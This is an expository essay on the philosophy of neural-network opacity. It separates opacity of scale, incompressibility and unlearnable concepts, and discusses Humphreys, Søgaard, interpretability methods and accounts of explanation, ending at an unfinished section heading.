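# What it means to call a neural network opaque: hard to compute or impossible to know

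## Three things people mean when they call a neural network opaque

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers that no programmer chose. Such networks recognise faces, predict the shapes of proteins and, as large language models, run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both people who build them and people who worry about them call them opaque, or black boxes. They can mean at least three things: that a network is too big for anyone to trace, that its behaviour has no short explanation, or that it uses concepts no human could grasp. People rarely say which they mean, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

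### Weights, activations and training

The basic part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, or parameters, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers that the units pass on are the network's activations, which change with the input.

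Some units are so simple that anyone can see what they compute from their weights and constant. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights 1 and 1 and a constant of −1. If both inputs are 1, the total is 1, and the unit passes on 1. Otherwise the total is 0 or −1, and the unit passes on 0, so it computes "and". A network consists of many such units in layers, each layer feeding the next. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) gives the layers their usual names: an input layer, an output layer, and hidden layers between them. A network with more than one hidden layer is called "deep".

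Engineers train the weights of a large network rather than setting them by hand. They start with more or less random weights, run the network on examples, and compute the loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones they wanted. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats these steps many times. For a language model, the examples are text, cut into word-pieces called tokens, and the wanted output is the next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

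The numbers inside a neural network can be open to inspection. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a language model with 2.8 trillion weights, and its report, *Kimi K3* (2026), offers all of them for download. Researchers can also record any activation, or change one and watch what happens, which is much harder to do with a brain. The philosopher Eamon Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), grants that networks are fully transparent in this mathematical sense. But the numbers come without an interpretation. In a simple formula for house prices, the multiplier on floor area is the value of a square metre, whereas nobody can say what a weight from the middle of Kimi K3 represents.

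Duede goes further and, following the philosopher Kathleen Creel, holds that people cannot know which algorithm a deep network carries out, because the algorithm arose in training. That inference seems hasty. The algorithm's origin explains why nobody knows it at the start, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could discover it, how long it would be, or whether a person who saw it would understand it.

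### Opaque to whom, about what, with what budget

A system is opaque to a person when they can't, with the resources they have, answer a particular question about why it behaves as it does. The same network may not be opaque if the question, the person or the resources are different.

Whether a network is opaque depends most on which question someone is asking about it, and leaving the question out produces disagreements that are not real. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, call the training of networks transparent and point out that students in a first course often write the code for it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls learning opaque even to designers with full access to the process. Both can be right, because textbooks explain what rule changes the weights, but there is mostly no answer yet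 to why a long run of those changes ended in one network and not a different one.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is about soldiers using AI, adopts Jenna Burrell's point that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. An engineer may understand a program that a soldier can't. More time, computers or assistants can also make it easy for someone to work out what they otherwise couldn't.

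Philosophers since Paul Humphreys have classified opacity in other ways. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), for instance, mentions Burrell's three sources of opacity, one of which is corporate or state secrecy. Secrecy is a real obstacle with commercial models, but releasing the weights removes only that obstacle.

### Three separate claims

Opacity of scale means an explanation exists in terms people could follow, but tracing the computation or finding the explanation takes too much work. Opacity of incompressibility means no explanation is much shorter than the network's full computation. Opacity of concepts means an explanation exists, and may be short, but uses concepts no human could acquire.

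| | Does an explanation exist? | How long is it? | Who could understand it? | What does finding it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Yes | Perhaps short | People | More than the budget |
| Incompressibility | Only the full computation, or something close to it | Nearly as long as the computation | Perhaps anyone, step by step | No price buys a short one |
| Concepts | Yes | Perhaps short | No human | Perhaps little |

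Kimi K3 illustrates the scale involved. For each token it uses 104 billion of its weights, because it sends the token through only 16 of the 896 "expert" sub-networks in a layer. Each weight in use requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this rule of thumb, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still does. That makes roughly $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations. A clerk doing one a second, without sleep, would need over 6,000 years to follow the model through a single token, and the rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another. Each step is simple enough for a schoolchild, but a clerk who finished them all would know which token comes out and might still have no idea why. Scale therefore makes it hard both to trace the arithmetic and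 to explain what it amounts to.

An account can be very hard to find even when it is short. In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that the 21-digit number $2^{67}-1$ is a product of smaller numbers, but he did not find any of them. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole found the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. For 27 years mathematicians knew that a short answer existed but not what it was, though anyone could have checked it with one long multiplication. A laptop now finds these factors in well under a second. For numbers of several hundred digits with two large prime factors, the answer would still fit in a few lines, but no published method finds it in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

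Incompressibility needs a different example, one with no pattern to find. Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces an object. A table that gives a yes or a no for every 20-bit input has $N = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ entries, so writing it out takes $N$ bits. If a coin toss decides each entry, could a program more than 20 bits shorter than the table reproduce it?

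Almost certainly not, and the reason is a count. There are $2^N$ possible tables. A program more than 20 bits shorter has at most $N-21$ bits, and the number of bit strings that short is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{N-21} = 2^{N-20} - 1.$$

Each program reproduces at most one table. So the share of tables that even the cleverest programmer can shorten by more than 20 bits is below $2^{N-20}/2^N = 2^{-20}$, which is less than one in a million.

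A neural network can't shorten the description either. A network that computes the table, together with a fixed program for running networks, is a description of the table, so its weights must hold about a million bits. At 16 bits a weight, that is roughly 65,000 weights with no pattern to discover. Even here, opacity depends on the question. There is no short way to state the network's general rule, but we can say that it outputs yes about half the time.

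A network could be opaque because it uses a concept that people can't learn. Suppose a network sorts photographs by a single rule, which is to answer yes when a picture is *blick* and shows fewer than three people. The network picks out blick pictures reliably, but no human ever learns to tell a new one from the rest, no matter how many examples or how much teaching they get. The rule would be useless to every human reader even though it is short and true.

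The supposition is stronger than it looks. Blick must have no short definition in existing words, or people could learn it from the definition. Acquiring the concept must also mean recognising new cases and reasoning with them. Working through the network's arithmetic on paper can't count, because then anyone with enough paper could acquire any concept a computer can apply. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can appear in different contexts, and they allow that some concepts inside networks may have no natural human description. This is much weaker than saying that no human could acquire them, since people who lack a word often coin one.

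Blick also shows that the length of a description depends on vocabulary. The rule takes one line in a language that has the word, and perhaps a whole book in a language that can describe only pixels. Switching between programming languages changes a description's length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But for a human reader, the missing definition may be the whole difficulty.

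### How the three come apart

Each of the three can occur without the others. Duede and Davey describe a case where scale is the only obstacle, though it doesn't involve a neural network. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof relied on a computer to check 1,834 graphs, which took over a month of continuous running. No human can check the proof step by step, but Appel and Haken knew exactly what the machine was doing at each point, and its method can be described briefly and used their own concepts.

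A smaller coin-toss table, with 10-bit inputs, illustrates incompressibility alone. It has 1,024 entries, which a person can read aloud in about seventeen minutes. The count above applies to any table longer than 20 bits, so a shorter description is just as unlikely as before. After reading the table, the person knows every entry but still has no rule. A very small network that receives "blick" as a ready-made input illustrates the problem of concepts alone.

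These problems can also occur together. A table that assigns a coin-toss result to each 40-bit input has no short description and would take about 35,000 years to read at one entry a second. A long search that tests every candidate for blickness has problems of both scale and concepts.

Neither "in principle" nor "in practice" corresponds to just one of these three meanings. Something is unknowable in principle if no amount of time, memory or help would let the inquirer know it. Opacity of scale is never of this kind, since by definition enough resources would end it, even if nobody will ever have enough. Incompressibility rules out a short explanation in principle, but reading the long one may take only fifteen minutes. Opacity of concepts is a limit in principle if humans cannot learn the concepts, and a practical one if they merely have not learned them yet. Some other reader might not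 face that limit at all. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* holds that machine learning will often bring opacity in principle, because the systems form their own models of patterns in data. That describes where the models come from, but does not establish whether they are too large, incompressible or based on concepts foreign to humans.

### How much work is too much

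Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, $n$. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. It takes exponential time if the number of steps multiplies by some constant whenever $n$ goes up by one, as $2^n$ does. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. A machine doing a billion steps a second would finish the first in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but only with time or memory that grows too fast to be feasible.

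NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every yes has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does any input make this network output yes?" is in NP because such an input is the evidence, and a computer can check it by running the network. coNP is the class where every no has such evidence. "Does this simple rule match the network's output on every input?" is in coNP because one counterexample proves that the answer is no. If the rule does match on every input, there may be no quick way to show that.

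A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which can be met in any of three ways. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open in November 2026, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Another post there, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), gives two reasons why most people in the field expect that no such algorithms exist: many have tried and failed to find one, and a single success would make every problem in NP easy. According to the post, neither reason is a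 proof.

Most results of this kind concern the worst case. They show that a problem is hard on some inputs, which doesn't imply that it is hard on typical ones. For example, 3-SAT is NP-hard, but programs based on a method called conflict-driven clause learning routinely solve very large 3-SAT problems from industry.

Growth rates can also be a poor guide to how hard a problem is at practical sizes. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, which many researchers had assumed was true. Anthropic published its own refutation soon after. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives a bound whose exponent grows like $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, a little more slowly than $n$. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm just tries every possibility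 when there are fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the result doesn't make any formula that anyone will ever write down easier to solve. Similarly, a theorem that explaining networks is hard as they grow may not imply that explaining a particular network of a fixed size is hard.

Undecidability is a stronger notion than intractability. A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. The classic example, which Alan Turing gave in 1936, is whether a program will ever stop. The answer may still be obvious for a particular program.

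### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its first difficulty is that single units are hard to use in explanations. Barez and colleagues report that a unit often responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated to human observers. One explanation, which they treat as a hypothesis, is that networks represent more things than they have units, so many patterns share the same units.

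Researchers therefore work with features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that they take to represent a concept. A feature is often a particular direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's strength should predict that the concept is present, and that changing this strength should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that remain. Training rewards it for rebuilding accurately and for using few features. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way, and they hope people can name many of them by looking at the inputs that activate them. Barez and colleagues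 warn that many of the extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

A circuit is a set of a network's units or features, along with the connections between them, that a researcher thinks carries out a particular computation. One common test is whether the circuit alone reproduces the model's performance on a set of examples. An explanation is faithful if it matches the network's computation, not just its answers on a few examples. Two networks can give the same answers on every test but compute them in different ways.

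### What evidence could tell them apart

If a good team studies a network for a year and still can't explain it, the network could be opaque in any of the three senses, so the failure alone isn't enough to determine which.

Evidence about scale shows how much time and computing it took to explain one behaviour, how that effort grows from small models to large ones, and how far automatic tools reduce it. Barez and colleagues already consider inspection by hand impractical at current model sizes. Hardness theorems also bear on this effort, with the caveats about worst cases and growth rates. If someone answers a question about a network with a short, faithful explanation that people understand, then scale was the only obstacle to answering it, however much effort the explanation took.

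Such a success also refutes incompressibility for that question. Supporting incompressibility is much harder. The counting argument covers nearly all tables, but a trained network is not a random draw from all tables. Its training data has regularities, which make short descriptions possible. The description length can't simply be measured either, because no algorithm computes it for every object. Engineers can shrink a network's file and check that it still behaves the same, which gives an upper bound on the description length, but a smaller file of numbers is not yet an explanation. And if a long search finds nothing, a short description may still exist that no one has found yet.

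For concepts, the evidence has to involve people. A catalogue of features is not enough because most interpretability research, according to Barez and colleagues, looks for concepts that humans readily understand. Their own definition of a feature at one point requires a human-interpretable concept. Such a search will find human concepts whether or not there are others. A better test is to pick a pattern that the network demonstrably relies on and that nobody can name, try to teach it to people, and see whether they can sort new cases better than people who had no lessons. If they can, the concept was learnable. If they can't, the problem may be the lessons, the pupils or the time they had. It would take repeated failures with good teachers and able pupils before the likelier explanation was that no human could learn the concept.

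## How philosophers have analysed opacity and explanation

Philosophers were arguing about opaque computation before deep networks were in wide use, and much of the later work starts from two definitions of opacity that Paul Humphreys gave for computer simulations. Others have since distinguished sources, levels and kinds of opacity. Most of these distinctions do not match the one between scale, incompressibility and concepts, so a philosopher who calls a network "essentially opaque" has usually not said which of the three is the problem.

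### Humphreys's two definitions

Humphreys (2009) wrote *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* in reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He thinks the new problem is that people now rely on computations they can't check. He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if they don't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps and assumptions that bear on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to them if knowing all these elements is "impossible, given the nature of X", where X is the person. A proof is opaque in the weaker sense to a student who hasn't read it yet. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to all humans.

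The phrase about the inquirer's nature covers limits of scale. Humans live for decades and calculate slowly, and Humphreys gives this kind of reason when he says that the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. But the phrase applies equally well to limits on which concepts humans can have. If human minds are closed to some concepts, as philosophers who write about cognitive closure suppose, then it is also impossible, given our nature, to know a step that uses one. In a footnote, Humphreys mentions "alien categories" and treats the question of how far humans could understand them as a version of the same challenge. The two limits call for different remedies, because someone who lived for 10,000 years could follow the clerk's arithmetic for one token of Kimi K3 but would still be unable to learn *blick*.

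Incompressibility fits the phrase less well, because if no short explanation exists, no inquirer could find one, whatever their nature. Humphreys comes close to this idea in his reply to Frigg and Reiss, who had imagined that mathematicians might one day discover functions that solve equations they can't yet solve. He accepts that such a discovery would remove the opacity. But opacity that a new formula could remove comes from the state of mathematics, so by his own definition it was never essential.

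The bigger difficulty is deciding which steps are "relevant". Humphreys says that a step in a proof may matter to one reader and be too trivial to count for another, but he doesn't take the matter further. If every arithmetical step counts, then a program that starts at zero and adds one a trillion times is essentially opaque to humans, since following it at one step a second would take over 31,000 years. Yet anyone can explain why it ends at a trillion. Even knowing every step may not be enough for understanding. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would give us only a mountain of tape, in which we would not know how to find turbulence or temperature.

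### Sources, levels and stakeholders

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. The first two are secrecy and most people's inability to read code, which education can fix. Neither is a reason to think that networks themselves resist explanation. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way humans reason and interpret meanings. Most writers on deep learning have this third source in mind. It combines two of the three senses of opacity, since the number of dimensions is a matter of scale and the way humans interpret meanings is a matter of concepts.

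In 2020, Kathleen Creel distinguished kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a computation. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular machine on a particular occasion. Run transparency can matter because chips that add numbers in a varying order can give slightly different outputs from the same weights and input. On an ordinary computer, for example, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Engineers can fix the order or record it, though this takes extra resources, so run opacity is mostly a matter of scale and record-keeping. Functional opacity is the interesting case for neural networks, and it could be opacity in any of the three senses.

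According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers in explainable AI implicitly treat opacity as an intrinsic property of a system, a by-product of its complexity and of the fact that it doesn't work with symbols. Carlos Zednik, in 2021, instead treated opacity as relative to stakeholders. Someone who is refused a loan needs to know which facts in the file led to the refusal, while the engineer who has to repair the system needs to know which part of it went wrong. These are different "relevant elements", so one explanation can make the system transparent to the applicant but not to the engineer. This partly fills the gap in Humphreys's definition. Opacity is still a factual matter on this view, because for a given person and question there is a fact about whether such an explanation exists and how long it is.

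In 2022, Florian Boge distinguished two dimensions of opacity. How-opacity concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned. What-opacity is more closely tied to concepts, because Boge worries that scientists may lack the ideas they need to make sense of a network's success, though they might still acquire them. Boge also holds that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, which could be tested by seeing what it takes to make a simpler model opaque.

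### Søgaard's test

Søgaard (2024) defines two kinds of opacity in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data.

Deep networks typically have five properties that various authors have blamed for their opacity. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a transparent model and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. Removing one property from a deep network and checking whether the network becomes transparent wouldn't identify the cause, because there may be several causes. Similarly, if a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

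One starting model is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules. Søgaard's example outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. The other is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities as if the clues were independent. Suppose both classes are equally likely at the start, and boxes make up 90% of class 1 and half of class 0. (The article misprints the last figure.) For a box, class 1 scores $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and class 0 scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the answer is 1. For a cylinder, the scores are 0.05 and 0.25, so the answer is 0. A person can do all of this by hand, including the training, which is only counting.

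| Property | Model that has it | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of parameters | Naive Bayes or a decision tree with millions of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: calculation with continuous values | Small Naive Bayes, which has it already | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: outputs not proportional to inputs | Small decision tree, which has it already | No | No |
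| Instrumentality: internal variables with no assigned meaning | Small tree with a compound variable such as mass | No | No |
| Incrementality: learning from batches of data in some order | Perceptron, a one-layer network | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference to the result |

The verdict on size rests mainly on a very large Naive Bayes classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. For a review with words $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the classifier computes

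$$\log\frac{P(\text{pos}\mid\text{review})}{P(\text{neg}\mid\text{review})}=\log\frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{pos})}{P(w_i\mid\text{neg})}.$$

Each word adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever the other words are. In Søgaard's example, a 50-word positive review has four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review has eight and four. We can calculate the odds by assuming that positive and negative reviews are equally common, that each positive word is twice as likely in a positive review, that each negative word is twice as likely in a negative one, and that all other words are neutral. The odds in favour of "positive" are then $2^{4-2}=4$ to 1 for the shorter review and $2^{8-4}=16$ to 1 for the longer. We can explain the second result by saying that these eight positive words outweigh these four negative ones. A 10,000-word review has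 800 positive words and 400 negative ones, which is too many for anyone to hold in mind. Søgaard's reply to the objection that we can still read the parameters one at a time is that many problems have no sparse solution, meaning that no handful of words determines the answer.

This seems right about the list of words but too strong about the explanation. "The positive words outnumber the negative ones two to one, and each counts equally" is short, true and complete. If the words had unequal weights, we could still report the total on each side, and find the effect of deleting any word by subtracting its weight. So the classifier is opaque only to someone who wants all 1,200 words in view at once, which is a mild form of opacity of scale. In a deep network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a model that adds up separate effects needs 21 numbers,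 whereas an arbitrary rule needs a table of over a million entries. Both kinds of model can be large, but only the additive kind can be so easily split into the effects of individual inputs.

Adding one property at a time also misses the effects of properties in combination. Suppose a network takes in a single number and each layer only multiplies it and adds a constant. However many layers it has, the network amounts to one multiplication and one addition. If each layer instead applies a rule with one bend, returning $2x$ when $x$ is at most ½ and $2-2x$ otherwise, the graph of a ten-layer network's output between 0 and 1 has 1,024 straight pieces. Neither depth nor a single bend produces this complexity alone. Søgaard considers the objection that the five properties matter in combination, and answers that some deep networks leave out nonlinear functions and that other large, instrumental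 and incremental methods, such as online random forests, have a reputation for transparency. The second point is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that size is enough for opacity. Still, the bent network has a short description, "apply this rule ten times", so a complicated graph doesn't prove that a network is incompressible.

Søgaard's argument is weakest on instrumentality. He adds a compound variable, mass (volume times density), to a small decision tree, and the tree stays clear. But every physics student already has the concept of mass. If we instead add *blick*, a variable nobody has a concept of, nobody understands the tree, even though it has only two rules. Søgaard could reply, as he does to a similar objection, that blick must be a complicated function of many pixels, so size is still to blame. But "face" is also a complicated function of many pixels, and we understand a tree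 that uses it, so the number of pixels can't be what makes blick harder to understand.

Søgaard also proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small models are inference-opaque, though he grants there is no proof that size is the only source of this opacity. A table of 64 entries filled in by coin tosses looks like a counterexample, since an expert who memorized it would still have no rule to explain its outputs. The hypothesis would survive only if we counted reading out the right entry as explaining why the table gives that output.

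### Why training ended where it did

The verdict on incrementality is easier to accept, as a perceptron with two inputs, two weights and no constant shows. It answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and its weights start at (0, 0). When it gets an example wrong or the sum is zero, it adds the example to its weights if the right answer was yes and subtracts it if the right answer was no. The training examples are (2, 1), which is a yes, and (−1, −2), which is a no. The weights become (2, 1) if the first example is presented first, and (1, 2) if the second is. Either set of weights classifies both examples correctly, so training changes nothing further. But given the new input (1, −1), the first perceptron gets a sum of 1 and answers yes, while the second gets −1 and answers no. Both had the same data and learning rule, so someone who doesn't know the order of the examples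 can't say why the first perceptron answers yes.

This is a missing record, though, rather than opacity in any of the three senses. Søgaard acknowledges that a network's training is inaccessible only if its history is missing, and engineers can save that history. For a large network, someone who has the history still faces a problem of scale, because each of perhaps millions of updates depends on all the weights at that moment.

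*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) starts from the case where the record of training is complete. It examines learning opacity, which covers the whole course of training, including grokking, where a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has mastered the training examples. The paper attributes this opacity to the sensitivity of training to the initial weights and the data, and to the feedback between each weight and all the others. It cites an experiment in which a network learned with one way of choosing initial weights and failed to learn at all with another. In another experiment, researchers altered a single training image too slightly for the eye to notice, and the trained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

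From this *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* concludes that learning opacity doesn't come from limited access or limited minds, and that some of it may be irreducible. The evidence doesn't get that far. One of its illustrations of sensitivity is the logistic map, $x_{n+1}=4x_n(1-x_n)$. Starting from 0.51 gives about 0.530 after ten steps, and starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. But mathematicians know an exact formula for this case,

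$$x_n=\sin^2\!\left(2^n\arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right),$$

which goes straight to any step. A process can magnify tiny differences and still have a one-line description. Nobody has such a formula for the training of a realistic network, and perhaps none exists, but sensitivity alone can't establish that.

*The Opacity of Descent*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the stronger claim that the optimisation of networks is a "regime of essential opacity". It argues that researchers can't foresee what kind of solution training will find, and that they understand the learned features only afterwards. This seriously limits design, but on Humphreys's definition, something people can understand afterwards is not essentially opaque to them.

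### One classifier under four accounts of explanation

All these definitions rely on explaining why a network did something, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. The disagreement matters in practice. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues trained a network on about 129,000 photographs of skin conditions, and it distinguished cancers from harmless growths about as well as dermatologists did. Suppose the network classifies the mole in a photograph as cancerous, and a doctor asks why.

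On James Woodward's interventionist account, we explain an outcome by finding what would have to be different for the outcome to change. Networks are well suited to this because anyone with the weights can alter a photograph, leave everything else alone and run the network again. In 2018 Akhila Narla and colleagues, some of whom had helped build the classifier, reported that it seemed more likely to call a mole malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In the training data, pictures with rulers were more often of cancers. If painting out the ruler changes the result from "cancer" to "harmless", the doctor has an explanation in Woodward's sense without knowing how the network works inside. But it is hard to choose what to alter, because a photograph at the resolution this network uses consists of 268,203 numbers, which form about 36 billion pairs, and changing one or two numbers will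 rarely do anything. The ruler experiment works because somebody thought of rulers. So the network is fairly transparent for causes that people can name, but opaque for the rest because of its scale, or perhaps because people lack the concepts to describe them.

On the mechanist account that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave in 2000, an explanation has to identify the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the result. The ruler experiment shows that rulers matter, but not which units detect a ruler or how they push the answer towards cancer. By this standard, the classifier stays opaque until someone has traced the circuit. The standard also makes incompressibility a problem, because a network might not divide into parts with separate jobs.

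David Marr, who studied vision, thought that we should understand an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what representations and steps it uses, and what physical medium it runs in. The mole classifier's makers know the third level well and the second hardly at all. At the first level, they trained it to recognise cancer, but the rulers give us reason to doubt that this is exactly what it computes. Zednik uses Marr's levels to sort stakeholders' questions, placing the patient's at the top and the engineer's lower down. In 1977 Marr also described a worst case, essentially opacity of incompressibility, in which many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". He suggested protein folding as a possible example.

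Other philosophers, including Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, argue that a false account can give real understanding if it is false in the right places. Physicists understand gases by pretending that molecules take up no space. By analogy, suppose a short checklist about a mole's shape, border and colour gives the same answer as the network on 95% of photographs. Someone who accepts idealisation could say that we now understand the network pretty well. Søgaard puts the underlying trade-off into a formula, which picks the simplified model that minimises

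$$\sum_{i}\ell(y_i^{a},y_i^{o})+\lambda\,\lVert\theta^{a}\rVert_0.$$

The first term adds up the disagreements between the simplified model's outputs, $y^a$, and the original's, $y^o$. The second counts the simplified model's parameters, and λ sets how much weight that count gets. If a network were incompressible, no small model would make the first term low.

A cautious dermatologist might still be wary of the checklist, with good reason. On 10,000 photographs, it disagrees with the network 500 times, and these may be the cases where the network detects something that doctors miss. The formula compares only answers, so a low score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Pruning has a more basic limit, because the network it leaves can still be large. Søgaard notes that some methods can remove 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started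 with a million still has 50,000.

### Understanding the mole instead of the network

Scientists often care less about the network than about the phenomenon they use it to study. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding the phenomenon is usually *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting what the model has learned to what happens in the world.

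Sullivan compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque. The first, the mole classifier, can help doctors understand which moles need attention and why, because they already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. The second, Deep Patient, was trained on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It can reveal correlations worth studying, but the link between the records and the medical problems is weaker, and the model seems to rely partly on such things as a doctor's earlier decision to order a test. The third network classified people as gay or straight from photographs on dating sites. With five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. But the network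 also used grooming and the style of the photographs, which are unrelated to such hormones, and Sullivan concludes that it gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

The comparison shows that opacity isn't the only limit on understanding, and it explains why a scientist can learn more from one black box than from another. But I think the claim that the networks are "equally opaque" needs more support, since it rests on their similar construction and nobody measured their opacity. Researchers also had to learn something about the third network to discover that it used grooming. Sullivan accepts that we need some high-level knowledge of how a model works, and suggests saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer. So evidence about the link and knowledge of the network are not fully separate.

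Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, is less optimistic, at least about scientists who merely train a network and read off its predictions. He rewrites a prediction as an argument. For a network that forecasts the weather, the first premise gives today's conditions, the second is that later conditions depend on earlier ones as the network's function describes, and the conclusion is tomorrow's weather. The second premise may well be true, but it isn't a recognisable law of nature, and it doesn't name causes, describe a mechanism, or bring the weather under a pattern that also explains other things. It might break down into statements that explain the weather in one of these ways, but we can't tell without knowing much more about the network. An ordinary weather simulation is different because its programmers put the laws of fluid motion into it.

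An apparent exception is a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of the planets. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the network's designers had built in Newton's second and third laws. Sullivan and Beisbart disagree less than they seem to. Sullivan is right that people can learn about the world with an opaque network if they have other evidence, and Beisbart is right that the network's prediction alone doesn't give them an explanation.

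### Trust without transparency

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in trusting a computation that is essentially opaque to them. They were writing about simulations, but others have applied the idea to AI. Their argument draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. Durán and Formanek give four grounds for thinking a simulation reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation: checking the code and comparing its results with data, testing whether the results hold when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

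This approach can justify quite a precise kind of trust in the mole classifier. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 new photographs drawn at random from some clinic, we can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below one in a thousand. But the figure holds only for photographs like those in the test. Sullivan points out that the training photographs were mostly of white skin, which makes the network unreliable on other skin. Similarly, if doctors at a clinic lay a ruler beside any mole that worries them, a network that looks for rulers could score well there and then fail on pictures that people take at home. A reliabilist can answer that we should test it on those pictures too, and often we should. Where we can't test in advance, knowing what the network relies on is one of the few ways to judge whether it will stay accurate. Durán and Formanek's argument therefore bears on how much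 a network's opacity matters, but doesn't show that the network is any less opaque.

Philosophical analysis can't measure that amount, though it can expose a bad inference, such as the step from "training is sensitive" to "training has no short description". We can't work out from a definition how long the shortest faithful account of the mole classifier is, or whether a dermatologist could learn the features it uses. Søgaard presents the claim about small models as an empirical hypothesis, and Beisbart finds that we can't tell whether a network contains an explanation until we know more about that network. That knowledge has to come from proofs about networks and from experiments on both networks and the people who try to understand them.

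## Undecidability proofs and why they say little about a given network

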